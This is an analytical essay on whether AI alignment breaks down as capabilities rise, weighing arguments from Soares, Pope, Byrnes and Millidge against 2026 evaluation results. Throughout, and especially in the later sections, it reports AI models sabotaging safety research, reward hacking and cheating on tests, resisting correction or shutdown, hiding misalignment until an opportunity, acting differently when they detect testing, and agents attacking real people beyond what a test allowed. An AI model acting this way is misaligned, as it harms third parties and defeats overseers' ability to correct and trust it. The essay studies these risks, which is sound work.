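Collier claims that gradual progress would give people more than one shot. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms responds by comparing the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers have only just detected. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but they still get only one real chance to deflect it. He thinks present research is relevant but insufficient for so hard a problem. He calls it very plausible that studying weaker AIs will make people better at alignment, provided that it doesn't lull them into a false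 sense of security.

Harms says that people get only one shot, however closely dangerous AIs resemble today's. He is right, but the resemblance still affects how likely people are to miss, and practice on smaller asteroids could greatly improve their chances.

The argument over MIRI's *The Problem* began with its claim that as soon as an AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. Greenblatt objected that this hadn't been true of chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming. A commenter who broadly agreed with MIRI admitted that the wording was hyperbolic. He suggested it might be better to say that once AIs can compete with human professionals at a task, humans usually can't keep up for more than a few years, and he asked whether that would change the main point.

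A critic thought that several years with AIs near human level would change a great deal. People could put the AIs to work on alignment, study when and why they become misaligned, and use them for jobs that nobody would trust to a superintelligence. When asked whether a three-year window would alter the conclusion, the critic answered that it would make takeover much harder to analyse and, after the analysis, about a third as likely. Reducing MIRI's estimate of more than 90% by that factor would leave roughly 30%.

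Someone who had helped edit the essay replied that the optimists were too sure what the window would look like. Their hopes included AIs that solve alignment, a breakthrough in understanding how AIs think, and a pause at the last moment. The editor found each of these wild and thought that if one failed, the others probably would too, so having many of them didn't make success probable. Simplicia makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky, saying that the dangers are linked and so he can't multiply them into near-certain failure, but neither side has measured how strong the links are.

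Shlegeris thought an account of the danger should mention the possibility of two years with near-human AIs, even if those years were very unlikely to save anyone, because many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI on this point. He said his complaint was mainly about this omission, not about what people should do. He compared it to warning that an enemy will invade America's east coast when you have no idea which coast it will choose. The editor defended the essay by arguing that speed doesn't matter, and answered that it wasn't clear an attack on the west coast would be any better. But the editor was only about 70% confident that most of the essay's points also hold if takeoff is slow.

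### How good an AI's motives have to be

The rising requirement is most threatening if a superintelligence must have exactly the right values. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote on the question shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts that an AI must have exactly the right values if it cares about the long-term future and reshapes the world as thoroughly as it can. Even slightly wrong values in such an AI may lead to a world worth almost nothing to people.

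He doesn't think anyone needs to build an AI like that. Developers can aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and he argues that such AIs leave much more room for error. Their most important trait is an aversion to certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. An AI with a similar rule against seizing power could keep to it even if its other motives were quite strange. Image-recognition systems are a rough precedent, since they make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training.

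Carlsmith also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume takeover would be so easy for the AI that even a faint wish for power would make it try. If takeover is difficult, the AI has to weigh that wish against its scruples, its fear of failing and its contentment with the alternative. Each of these raises the chance of success at which its incentives would flip in favor of an attempt. He finds this most plausible for AIs of intermediate ability, which he wants people to use to make later AIs safe.

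His answer has a weakness, which he discusses. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying, and this becomes more likely the more routes to power it has. Suppose its scruples rule out 99% of the routes. If it has ten routes, there will probably be none left, but if it has a thousand, there will be about ten, and the same scruples will no longer protect anyone. This may be the best argument for the raised-requirement reading, because the number of routes can grow smoothly while the AI's motives stay the same.

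Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations, and that the problem of the first safety-critical try remains. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and wants people to move beyond that stage quickly. So he gives a reason to think that imperfect alignment can be enough during the years when near-human AIs would be most useful, but he doesn't show that it stays enough as AIs get stronger.

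### Where the discontinuity goes

The defence succeeds against anyone who thinks that smooth progress guarantees safety. An AI can improve at a steady pace and still fail abruptly and irreversibly, because its incentives reverse, because it finds a course of action that its scruples don't rule out, or because all its safeguards fail at once. To that extent, Collier sets too strong a requirement when she says the argument needs a radical discontinuity in capabilities.

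But the strong reading says that failure is nearly certain, and a possible way to fail doesn't establish that. Yudkowsky also needs the claim that people can learn too little from weaker AIs. This claim still requires a discontinuity, but in how much people can learn about one generation of AIs from the previous one, rather than in capabilities.

Deception is the best reason to expect a jump there. If AIs behave well because they are waiting for an opportunity, years of good behaviour may be almost no evidence of what they will do when it comes. The argument is then nearly complete without any leap in capabilities. It still requires that AIs have hostile goals before they can win, or acquire them at about that time, and that nobody finds out. Shlegeris disputes the timing, and the dragon story doesn't settle it.

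Without deception, the defence has to rely either on many things changing together, which makes the argument depend on speed again, or on people wasting the time they have. The second may well be true, and it requires no discontinuity. But it would mean that a slow and careful project might succeed, which Yudkowsky told the dragon story to deny.

The defence also changes what its users are predicting. In the original account of the sharp left turn, alignment fails to generalize when capabilities do. In the story of the patient schemer, the AI was misaligned all along, and in the story of the thousand routes, its alignment has not worsened. Someone who drops the claim of a leap in capabilities and relies on these stories may still have a serious argument for catastrophe, but it is no longer an argument that alignment breaks down during a transition. Changing arguments openly is fine, but it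 is equivocation to then cite the danger as evidence that the sharp left turn Soares described is coming.

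## What each supporting argument would establish

There are four main arguments that alignment breaks down during a transition, and not merely that a hostile AI might wait for its chance. Soares combines three of them in his 2022 post, so readers can easily credit one argument with a conclusion that only another supports. Even if all their premises are true, the four arguments don't all support the same reading.

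### The attractor well

Soares compares the structure behind good thinking to the laws of arithmetic, which explain what happens when four people pool their apples and divide them between two. He argues that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about thinking, and that these lessons have a similarly simple structure. But this structure doesn't determine what the AI uses its thinking for, which Soares calls a "free parameter", and nothing similar pulls that toward the developers' goals.

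In a passage that *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* quotes, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" when an AI has a wrong belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects whatever produced them. But if an AI's goals lead to the right behaviour in every training case and the wrong behaviour elsewhere, he says, training has no failure to correct.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives a more detailed version. If developers mean to train a model on weather data but accidentally use the Spanish Wikipedia, the model won't learn much about the weather, but it will still learn other things. Mistakes in alignment training have no such side benefit. If the people rating a model's answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, it learns to be agreeable. A truly aligned AI might even do worse in training, because it wouldn't tell its graders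 everything they wanted to hear and might waste effort considering whether a task such as solving ten million calculus problems was the best use of its time.

The difference continues after training. A model might have picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. When its simulation of a suspension bridge goes wrong, it has a reason to track down the error and stop trusting the rule. If the model has learned to be nice but also to make people dependent on it, it may notice the second desire, but it can judge that desire only by its other desires, and no failed simulation will give it a reason to drop one rather than another.

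If all this is true, the asymmetry reading is true too. But goals that don't correct themselves don't necessarily get worse. The model could remain exactly as manipulative as before while its abilities grow, which might lead to a raised requirement but not to a breakdown. The Goodfire essay mentions one way things could get worse, which is that the model might reflect on its niceness and its flattery and merge them into a new trait with very different consequences. It doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

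A free parameter can also have a good value if developers work to give it one. The argument doesn't establish speed either. A system could approach good reasoning at any pace, although the image of a well suggests a fast one.

### The evolution analogy

In the evolution analogy, natural selection shaped humans for one thing, passing on their genes. Humans then became capable of far more than selection had directly prepared them for. They could have started eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, but they went on enjoying good food and invented condoms. If training an AI is enough like natural selection, a capable AI will likewise not adopt the goal its training rewarded.

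The evolution analogy would support the asymmetry reading very directly. Soares remarks that cleverer humans are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their pleasure in a meal with calculations about reproduction. Evolution also provides an example of alignment breaking down, since human drives once led people to reproduce about as well as they could, but no longer do. It is the only one of the four arguments based on an actual leap in capabilities. But contraception came long after that leap, so if the analogy were perfect, an AI's alignment would hold for some time after its capabilities took off.

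Writers disagree about how badly humans turned out by evolution's standards. As Byrnes summarizes them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that humans turned out rather well. Birth rates in most countries are below replacement level, but humans haven't gone extinct, most of them still want children, and their descendants may one day colonize the universe. One participant in a discussion of *The evolution argument sucks* says that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. Whether this counts as alignment seems to be a matter of interpretation, so it is hard to predict extinction from this precedent.

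A single precedent can't make the outcome nearly certain. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after it has happened s times in n trials. With one occurrence in one trial, the result is two-thirds. The formula is crude, but a much higher estimate would have to come from knowledge of how AI training works.

### Samin's mechanism

Mikhail Samin, a reviewer on the AI Alignment Forum, thinks people overlooked the mechanism in Soares's post. In his account, training replaces a network's loose collection of rules of thumb with a coherent agent, and nothing makes that agent keep the old goals.

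Samin describes two ways this could happen. Some parts of the network may be slightly better than others at pursuing goals, so each step of training makes the whole network a little more like them, until it has their goals. Or the change could resemble grokking, in which a network switches from a makeshift solution to a general one.

Unlike the attractor well, this would explain how an AI could lose alignment it already had, so it supports the breakdown reading, at least as a possibility. But a lack of pressure to keep the old goals doesn't imply pressure to abandon them. The new agent still has to do well at everything its developers reward, including their alignment training, so its goals must at least produce good behaviour there. Samin says that the goals "could be quite different" from the old ones, which leaves open how severe the breakdown would be and how likely it is.

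In the grokking version, the change in goals would be abrupt, but only within a training run. Developers could still spend months testing the finished model before releasing it. The sudden-breakdown reading would hold only if the new agent got past those tests, or if the change happened in a model that people were already using.

### Correctability against competence

Soares also argues that a capable AI has reasons to resist shutdown, whatever its goals are. Developers can train it to accept correction, but he expects it to lose this habit as its thinking improves, just as people stopped making certain arithmetic mistakes once they understood arithmetic.

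Soares developed this idea in a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, attributes to Soares the view that there are deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous. A comment on the post describes one way the danger could arise. Good researchers who get stuck ask why they wanted a particular result and how else they could achieve that purpose. Suppose an AI is working on how to make itself correctable and finds that the original idea is impossible. If it asks the same question about its own main goals, it may start looking for loopholes, and it is most likely to find them where its goals differ from the ones people meant it to have. The commenter gives this argument much less weight than Soares does.

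If sound, the argument shows that one part of alignment, the willingness to accept correction, would break down. That would be severe, because people could no longer repair whatever else was wrong. But an AI that already wanted what its developers wanted would have much less reason to resist them. The argument therefore depends on another, such as the attractor well, to explain why the AI's goals would be wrong in the first place. It doesn't require a jump, because the pressure to get around correction could build over many generations of models.

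Soares considers a bad result overwhelmingly likely by default. Byrnes, who looked at the same exchange, described this step as neither fine by default nor doomed. He wanted to know more about how the AI would learn before forming a strong opinion.

The attractor well explains why an AI's goals would be wrong, and the conflict over correction explains why it would stop letting people fix them. Together they make a reasonable case for a breakdown, but neither gives any reason to expect a leap. The case for a leap has to rely mostly on the argument from evolution.

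### Pope on why humans leapt ahead

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genetic changes accumulate. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

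Pope argues that human progress sped up so sharply because evolution had been discarding nearly everything each generation learned. To repeat this, he says, AI developers would have to create a learning process whose objective excludes human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that created it, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded, but that is no evidence that other companies' cars will.

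Pope also denies that contraception is an example of failed generalization. Modern people grow up in the modern world and their brains learn from its rewards, so comparing them with their ancestors compares two separate training runs, not one mind trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. If Pope is right, evolution doesn't support even the asymmetry reading.

His earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, recommends studying how a person's learning and reward circuitry produce that person's values. This is closer to AI training, but he claims only that it is far more informative than evolution, not that it tells us much. It doesn't clearly favour the optimists either. Learning calculus doesn't usually make people abandon their friends, but Byrnes points out that people's goals and values can change over decades, and he thinks that is the right comparison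 for an AI that keeps learning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard is too strict. He argues that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that humans had a second leap, when farming societies rapidly became far more capable than other human groups. Culture already existed by then, so its arrival can't explain the second leap.

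Byrnes instead objects that Pope explains how people transmit ideas but says little about how they choose the good ones and keep building on them, which Byrnes considers essential to open-ended learning. He also expects the next 100,000 years to be even stranger than the last 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans merely removed one bottleneck.

Pope accepts that AI capabilities might take off quickly, because AIs might speed up AI research or seek out new data that gives them new abilities. But he expects both kinds of progress to be less abrupt than the human leap, and alignment to mostly survive them. To show why, he lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent improvements in capabilities. He expects none of the improvements to ruin any of the techniques, though some of the 88 pairs would need ordinary engineering to work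 together. He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Anyone can test his prediction by trying a pair.

This is the most direct argument against the breakdown reading, but its sample favors the argument. Most of the eleven improvements make training or running a model more efficient, and none enables a model to learn on its own for months. Pope himself considers the second route riskier, because an AI that repeatedly chooses its own training data could drift away from human values.

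### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training for us to draw many detailed lessons from it, so he imagines a demigod called Ev instead. Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to be as good as possible at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa at that time, sees them behave as she hoped, and leaves them alone until 2025.

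When Ev returns, people are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video game landscapes without leaving the house, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their drives haven't changed, but they have created a world she never imagined when she chose those drives, and the drives now lead to very different behaviour.

The story avoids several of Pope's objections because Ev plans ahead and tests her work, as AI developers do. If AI development resembles the story, the breakdown reading is true even if no training process replaces one set of goals with another. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how bad the results would be. He says nobody can tell whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and he never specified exactly what she wanted. He concludes that developers should expect surprises, some of which might be unpleasant.

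### Millidge on judging and doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues directly against the asymmetry reading. He had read a remark in a technical paper that the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them. He concluded that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so alignment should generalize further than capabilities.

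Some of his evidence comes from AI. Reward models are often small additions to a much larger network and work well without much training. Language models learn a lot about human values from ordinary text because people love to discuss them. A judge can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, while an agent trying to achieve something in an uncertain world has to take risks.

He also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults criticize far more than they accomplish. Byrnes gives a similar example. He opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one, so people could give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

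All of this supports the claim that an AI will understand and recognize what people value. Soares grants much of that, since the systems in his OpenMind story give the right answers to moral questions, but he denies that those answers will motivate them. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty better than most people do without being motivated to be honest. Millidge's argument counts against the asymmetry reading only if the part of the AI that judges well also controls what it does.

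Millidge recognizes the gap. He considers it trivial to make an AI pursue a given measure of value if the AI chooses actions by explicitly predicting their results. But AIs also learn habits directly from reward, and he says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in that part of them. He also warns that a reward model may have weaknesses that a stronger AI could find by optimizing directly for a high score. Checking a proof is safe because a false proof fails however clever its author is, but an AI could search for plans that only look good to the judge.

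The charge of equivocation can therefore apply to the optimists too. Millidge's title is about alignment, while most of his reasons concern the ability to judge. But he says early on that he is treating the two together, and his reasons support his more limited final conclusion that AIs are increasingly unlikely to fail to understand human values. Quoting only the title to show that AIs will do what people want would be equivocation.

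### How far the AI learns without supervision

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much an AI learns on its own. He agrees with the optimists that a real desire to be helpful can guide an AI in a wide range of situations. The pessimists ask whether that desire would last as the AI repeatedly changed its understanding of the world and discovered new options.

People can help it last by staying involved. When a person and an AI discover something together, the person can say what they think of the new possibilities before the AI acts on them. Ev never did this, because she spent the whole 100,000 years on Mount Olympus. Byrnes says people use language models in this kind of collaboration today, and he suspects many optimists have it in mind. But he doesn't expect the collaboration to continue once AIs can make progress without people.

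Byrnes is also sceptical of plans to have AIs do most of the alignment research. He can imagine AI tools making researchers 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold increase would require AIs that learn independently, the kind whose alignment is in question. Better engineering might still help, because developers can try to inspect an AI's motives and set them directly, which Ev couldn't do. But Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to end in extinction.

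His proposal explains why the arguments on both sides can seem convincing. An AI can learn from physical evidence that it was wrong about bridges, even when no one is watching, but only people can correct its mistakes about what they want. While people keep correcting it, the AI gets both kinds of feedback, and Millidge's optimism is most plausible. As they do this less, alignment loses its source of correction and the asymmetry grows. How quickly this happens depends partly on how quickly companies choose to give AIs more independence, which none of the arguments for the turn establishes.

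The Goodfire essay argues that people reward the wrong behaviour even when they are watching, and that they will find it harder to recognize the right behaviour as AIs become more creative. If so, some asymmetry would remain even under close supervision.

In the table, "yes" means that the reading follows if all of the argument's premises are true. "Possible" means that the argument describes a way the reading could come true but doesn't show that it will.

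| Argument | Lag | Asymmetry | Raised requirement | Breakdown | Sudden breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor well | possible | yes | possible | possible | no support |
| Evolution analogy | yes | yes | no support | yes, but severity disputed | possible |
| Samin's mechanism | possible | yes | no support | possible | possible, if the switch is abrupt and tests miss it |
| Correctability against competence | yes, if the AI's goals are already wrong | yes, on the same condition | no support | yes, on the same condition | no support |
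| Byrnes's designer | yes | yes | no support | yes, but severity unknown | no support |
| Pope's objections | not addressed | remove the support from evolution | not addressed | count against it | count against it |
| Millidge's objection | not addressed | counts against it if good judgement controls action | not addressed | counts against it on the same condition | counts against it on the same condition |

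## What recent AI systems show about lag and breakdown

If alignment breaks down when capabilities leap, the first signs might appear during a period of very rapid capability growth, such as 2026. That year, AI models went from failing a hard reasoning test to nearly mastering it, and at least one leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Over the same months, researchers testing the models sometimes found them behaving badly.

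### Higher scores and a faster pace

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the organisation ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. Around the start of June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

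Those scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also lists results from an adapted setup, which preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so the model can build on earlier work. Strands Agents, a software project, used its own setup to run Anthropic's Opus 5.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted or custom setup |
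|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (around June) | 1.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The software around a model accounts for a lot of the difference between scores, even though a rise from 1.5% to 62.7% in about three months looks like a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the company tripled the score of its existing GPT-5.6 Sol model by turning on settings that retain its reasoning and condense its history. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

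A test like this can also make smooth improvement look abrupt. Suppose solving a game takes thirty correct steps in a row. If an AI's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of games it solves rises from about 4% to about 74%.

The scores fit one version of Krakovna's Claim 1b quite well, in which many skills improve smoothly until a single missing piece stops holding them back. Here the missing piece was largely memory, which engineers could supply without retraining the model. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model's alignment once and relies on the result, because someone else can later make the same model far more capable by changing the software it runs in. The scores leave open whether models still lack the open-ended autonomous learning that Byrnes found missing in 2025. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and invented its own shorthand for them, but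 only in games where success is easy to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a broader measure of speed. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

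The estimate is rough. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

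The acceleration does little to support Claim 1b, because Anthropic's models still passed through the intermediate levels of ability. It does support Claim 3, that people might not be able to intervene in time. If the pace doubled, anyone counting on two years between one level of ability and the next would have only one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved, so people might also find it harder to tell which level a model had reached.

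### Whether alignment fell

Alignment doesn't seem to have fallen overall during the same period, although some kinds of misbehaviour got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls the model the world's most intelligent and aligned, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in making that claim.

Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are more useful. AISI checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research they were supposed to be helping with, using methods developed from those in Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). None of the models did so unprompted. AISI then placed them partway through an attempt at sabotage to see if they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview, a very capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, continued 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus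 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did.

Opus 4.7 did no worse than Opus 4.6, as it should have if greater capability simply wore alignment away. Models in earlier rounds had also often refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did. However, AISI cautions that its methods are still in development, and Mythos Preview's 7% is at least a hint that a large gain in capability can come with worse behaviour.

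The evidence from cheating on tasks is less encouraging. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that routinely write the expected answers into their programs, train on the test set or play down problems to score well. According to Redwood, this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles that of an AI trying to get a good score. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

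The 2026 record fits the raised-requirement reading better than it fits a general breakdown or steady improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview made the usual mistakes less often than any earlier model, but that people were likely to give it more important work and watch it less closely. Anthropic described it as both its most aligned model and the one whose failures could be most dangerous. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as great, even though alignment has improved.

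### Sudden changes without new capabilities

Experiments in 2025 showed that alignment can collapse quickly in a model that has hardly become more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

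The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of code but had the user request it for a security class, the model stayed aligned on other topics. The model trained on the first set of examples seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give flawed code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from training on bad medical advice, even in very small models. Turner and colleagues found that the direction in which training pushed the model's weights turned sharply within a short stretch of training, and that this corresponded to an abrupt shift towards misaligned behaviour.

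Both teams had deliberately chosen harmful training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice by studying reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task properly. They taught a model about some ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's training process where those cheats worked. At about the point the model learned to cheat, its scores on all their measures of misalignment rose sharply. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

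In these experiments, alignment got much worse without a matching gain in capabilities. This supports Shah's view that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot between versions even if its capabilities grow smoothly. It doesn't support the sudden-breakdown reading, on which a loss of alignment should come with a gain in capabilities. The cause was also fairly ordinary, since the models had learned from examples of bad behaviour or been rewarded for it.

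But the experiments make the good behavior of today's models less reassuring. A few thousand narrow examples undid much of GPT-4o's alignment training, but no comparably narrow set would undo its general ability to program. That difference is some evidence for the asymmetry reading.

The experiments also differ in how easily developers could repair the damage. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations like those used in the training, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks with tools. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training helped. Oddly, it also helped to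 tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated, but it no longer became misaligned in other ways.

### Drift during training

Alignment can also get worse slowly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or whatever would score well with the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

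The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained saved copies of the model from different stages of the run, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. Some versions learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The team then tested whether each version would break a promise to its supervisor to complete a task.

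A model from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a model from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 programming tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. When users and OpenAI's leaders disagreed, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

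The later documents always described two parties who wanted opposite things, because changing the model's beliefs about only one party's preferences had proved misleading. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders and then gave it documents about what EU law favours. The model inferred that the leaders must agree with EU law and changed its behaviour accordingly.

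Training o3 purely for ability made it more likely to side with the grader against its developers. This is the best evidence for the asymmetry reading among these experiments, but it comes from one training run without the safety training developers would normally add. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after similar training. So the drift may depend on the model or on how much of this training it receives.

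Alexander Meinke, an Apollo researcher who worked on the o3 study, and six others, including Shlegeris, have begun to work out why such traits spread. Their Apollo Research paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that training puts on a trait. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as trying to please the grader.

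*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

where z is the trait, w is the reward, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov(w, z) measures how far the two rise and fall together. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to accompany things that do. In a small simulation with a fixed list of possible actions, traits that correlated with reward became more common, and traits that correlated negatively with it became rarer.

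Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share of grader-guessing answers rises to about 23% after one round, 61% after ten, and 91% after twenty.

If the trait starts at one answer in a thousand, it will still be below 4% after twenty rounds, and most tests would miss it or show a result that looks like noise. After forty rounds it will be at about 60%. A developer who tested the model only at those two points would think that its alignment had suddenly collapsed, even though the pressure had stayed the same throughout. Measuring too rarely can therefore make drift look like a breakdown. Averaging over too many kinds of behaviour could also make a real breakdown look like drift.

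A gradual change in how developers train models could also have an abrupt result. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, until variety crosses a boundary and reward-seeking dominates. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed to cross the boundary, but enough variety always crosses it. A company that kept adding new kinds of tasks to its training might notice little difference for several generations of models and then a large one. This is only a toy model, and nobody knows where the boundary would be for a real AI.

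### Noticing and repairing failures

Whether any of this leads to disaster depends partly on whether developers notice it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, the institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed.

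In October, AISI published an investigation of why one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had behaved this way. AISI replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This is a small example of Soares's claim that an AI can know the right answer to a moral question without acting on it.

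Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising a test. This problem had been growing for some time. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at telling when it was in a test, and that Mythos Preview seemed better at this than Opus 4.6.

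Researchers can partly get around this by looking inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that found signs of attention to the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where grading appeared in neither the task nor the model's written reasoning. They also describe an experiment in which weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour. A similar method could weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, although nobody can be sure the method would remove it completely.

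Anthropic's search after a separate group of incidents shows how much effort it can take to notice misbehaviour. In four tests of hacking ability, Claude had open internet access by mistake, although its instructions described a simulation without it. Anthropic used an automated filter to look for similar cases, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is evidence that serious failures of this kind were rare, but it depends on a Claude model recognising misbehaviour by other Claude models.

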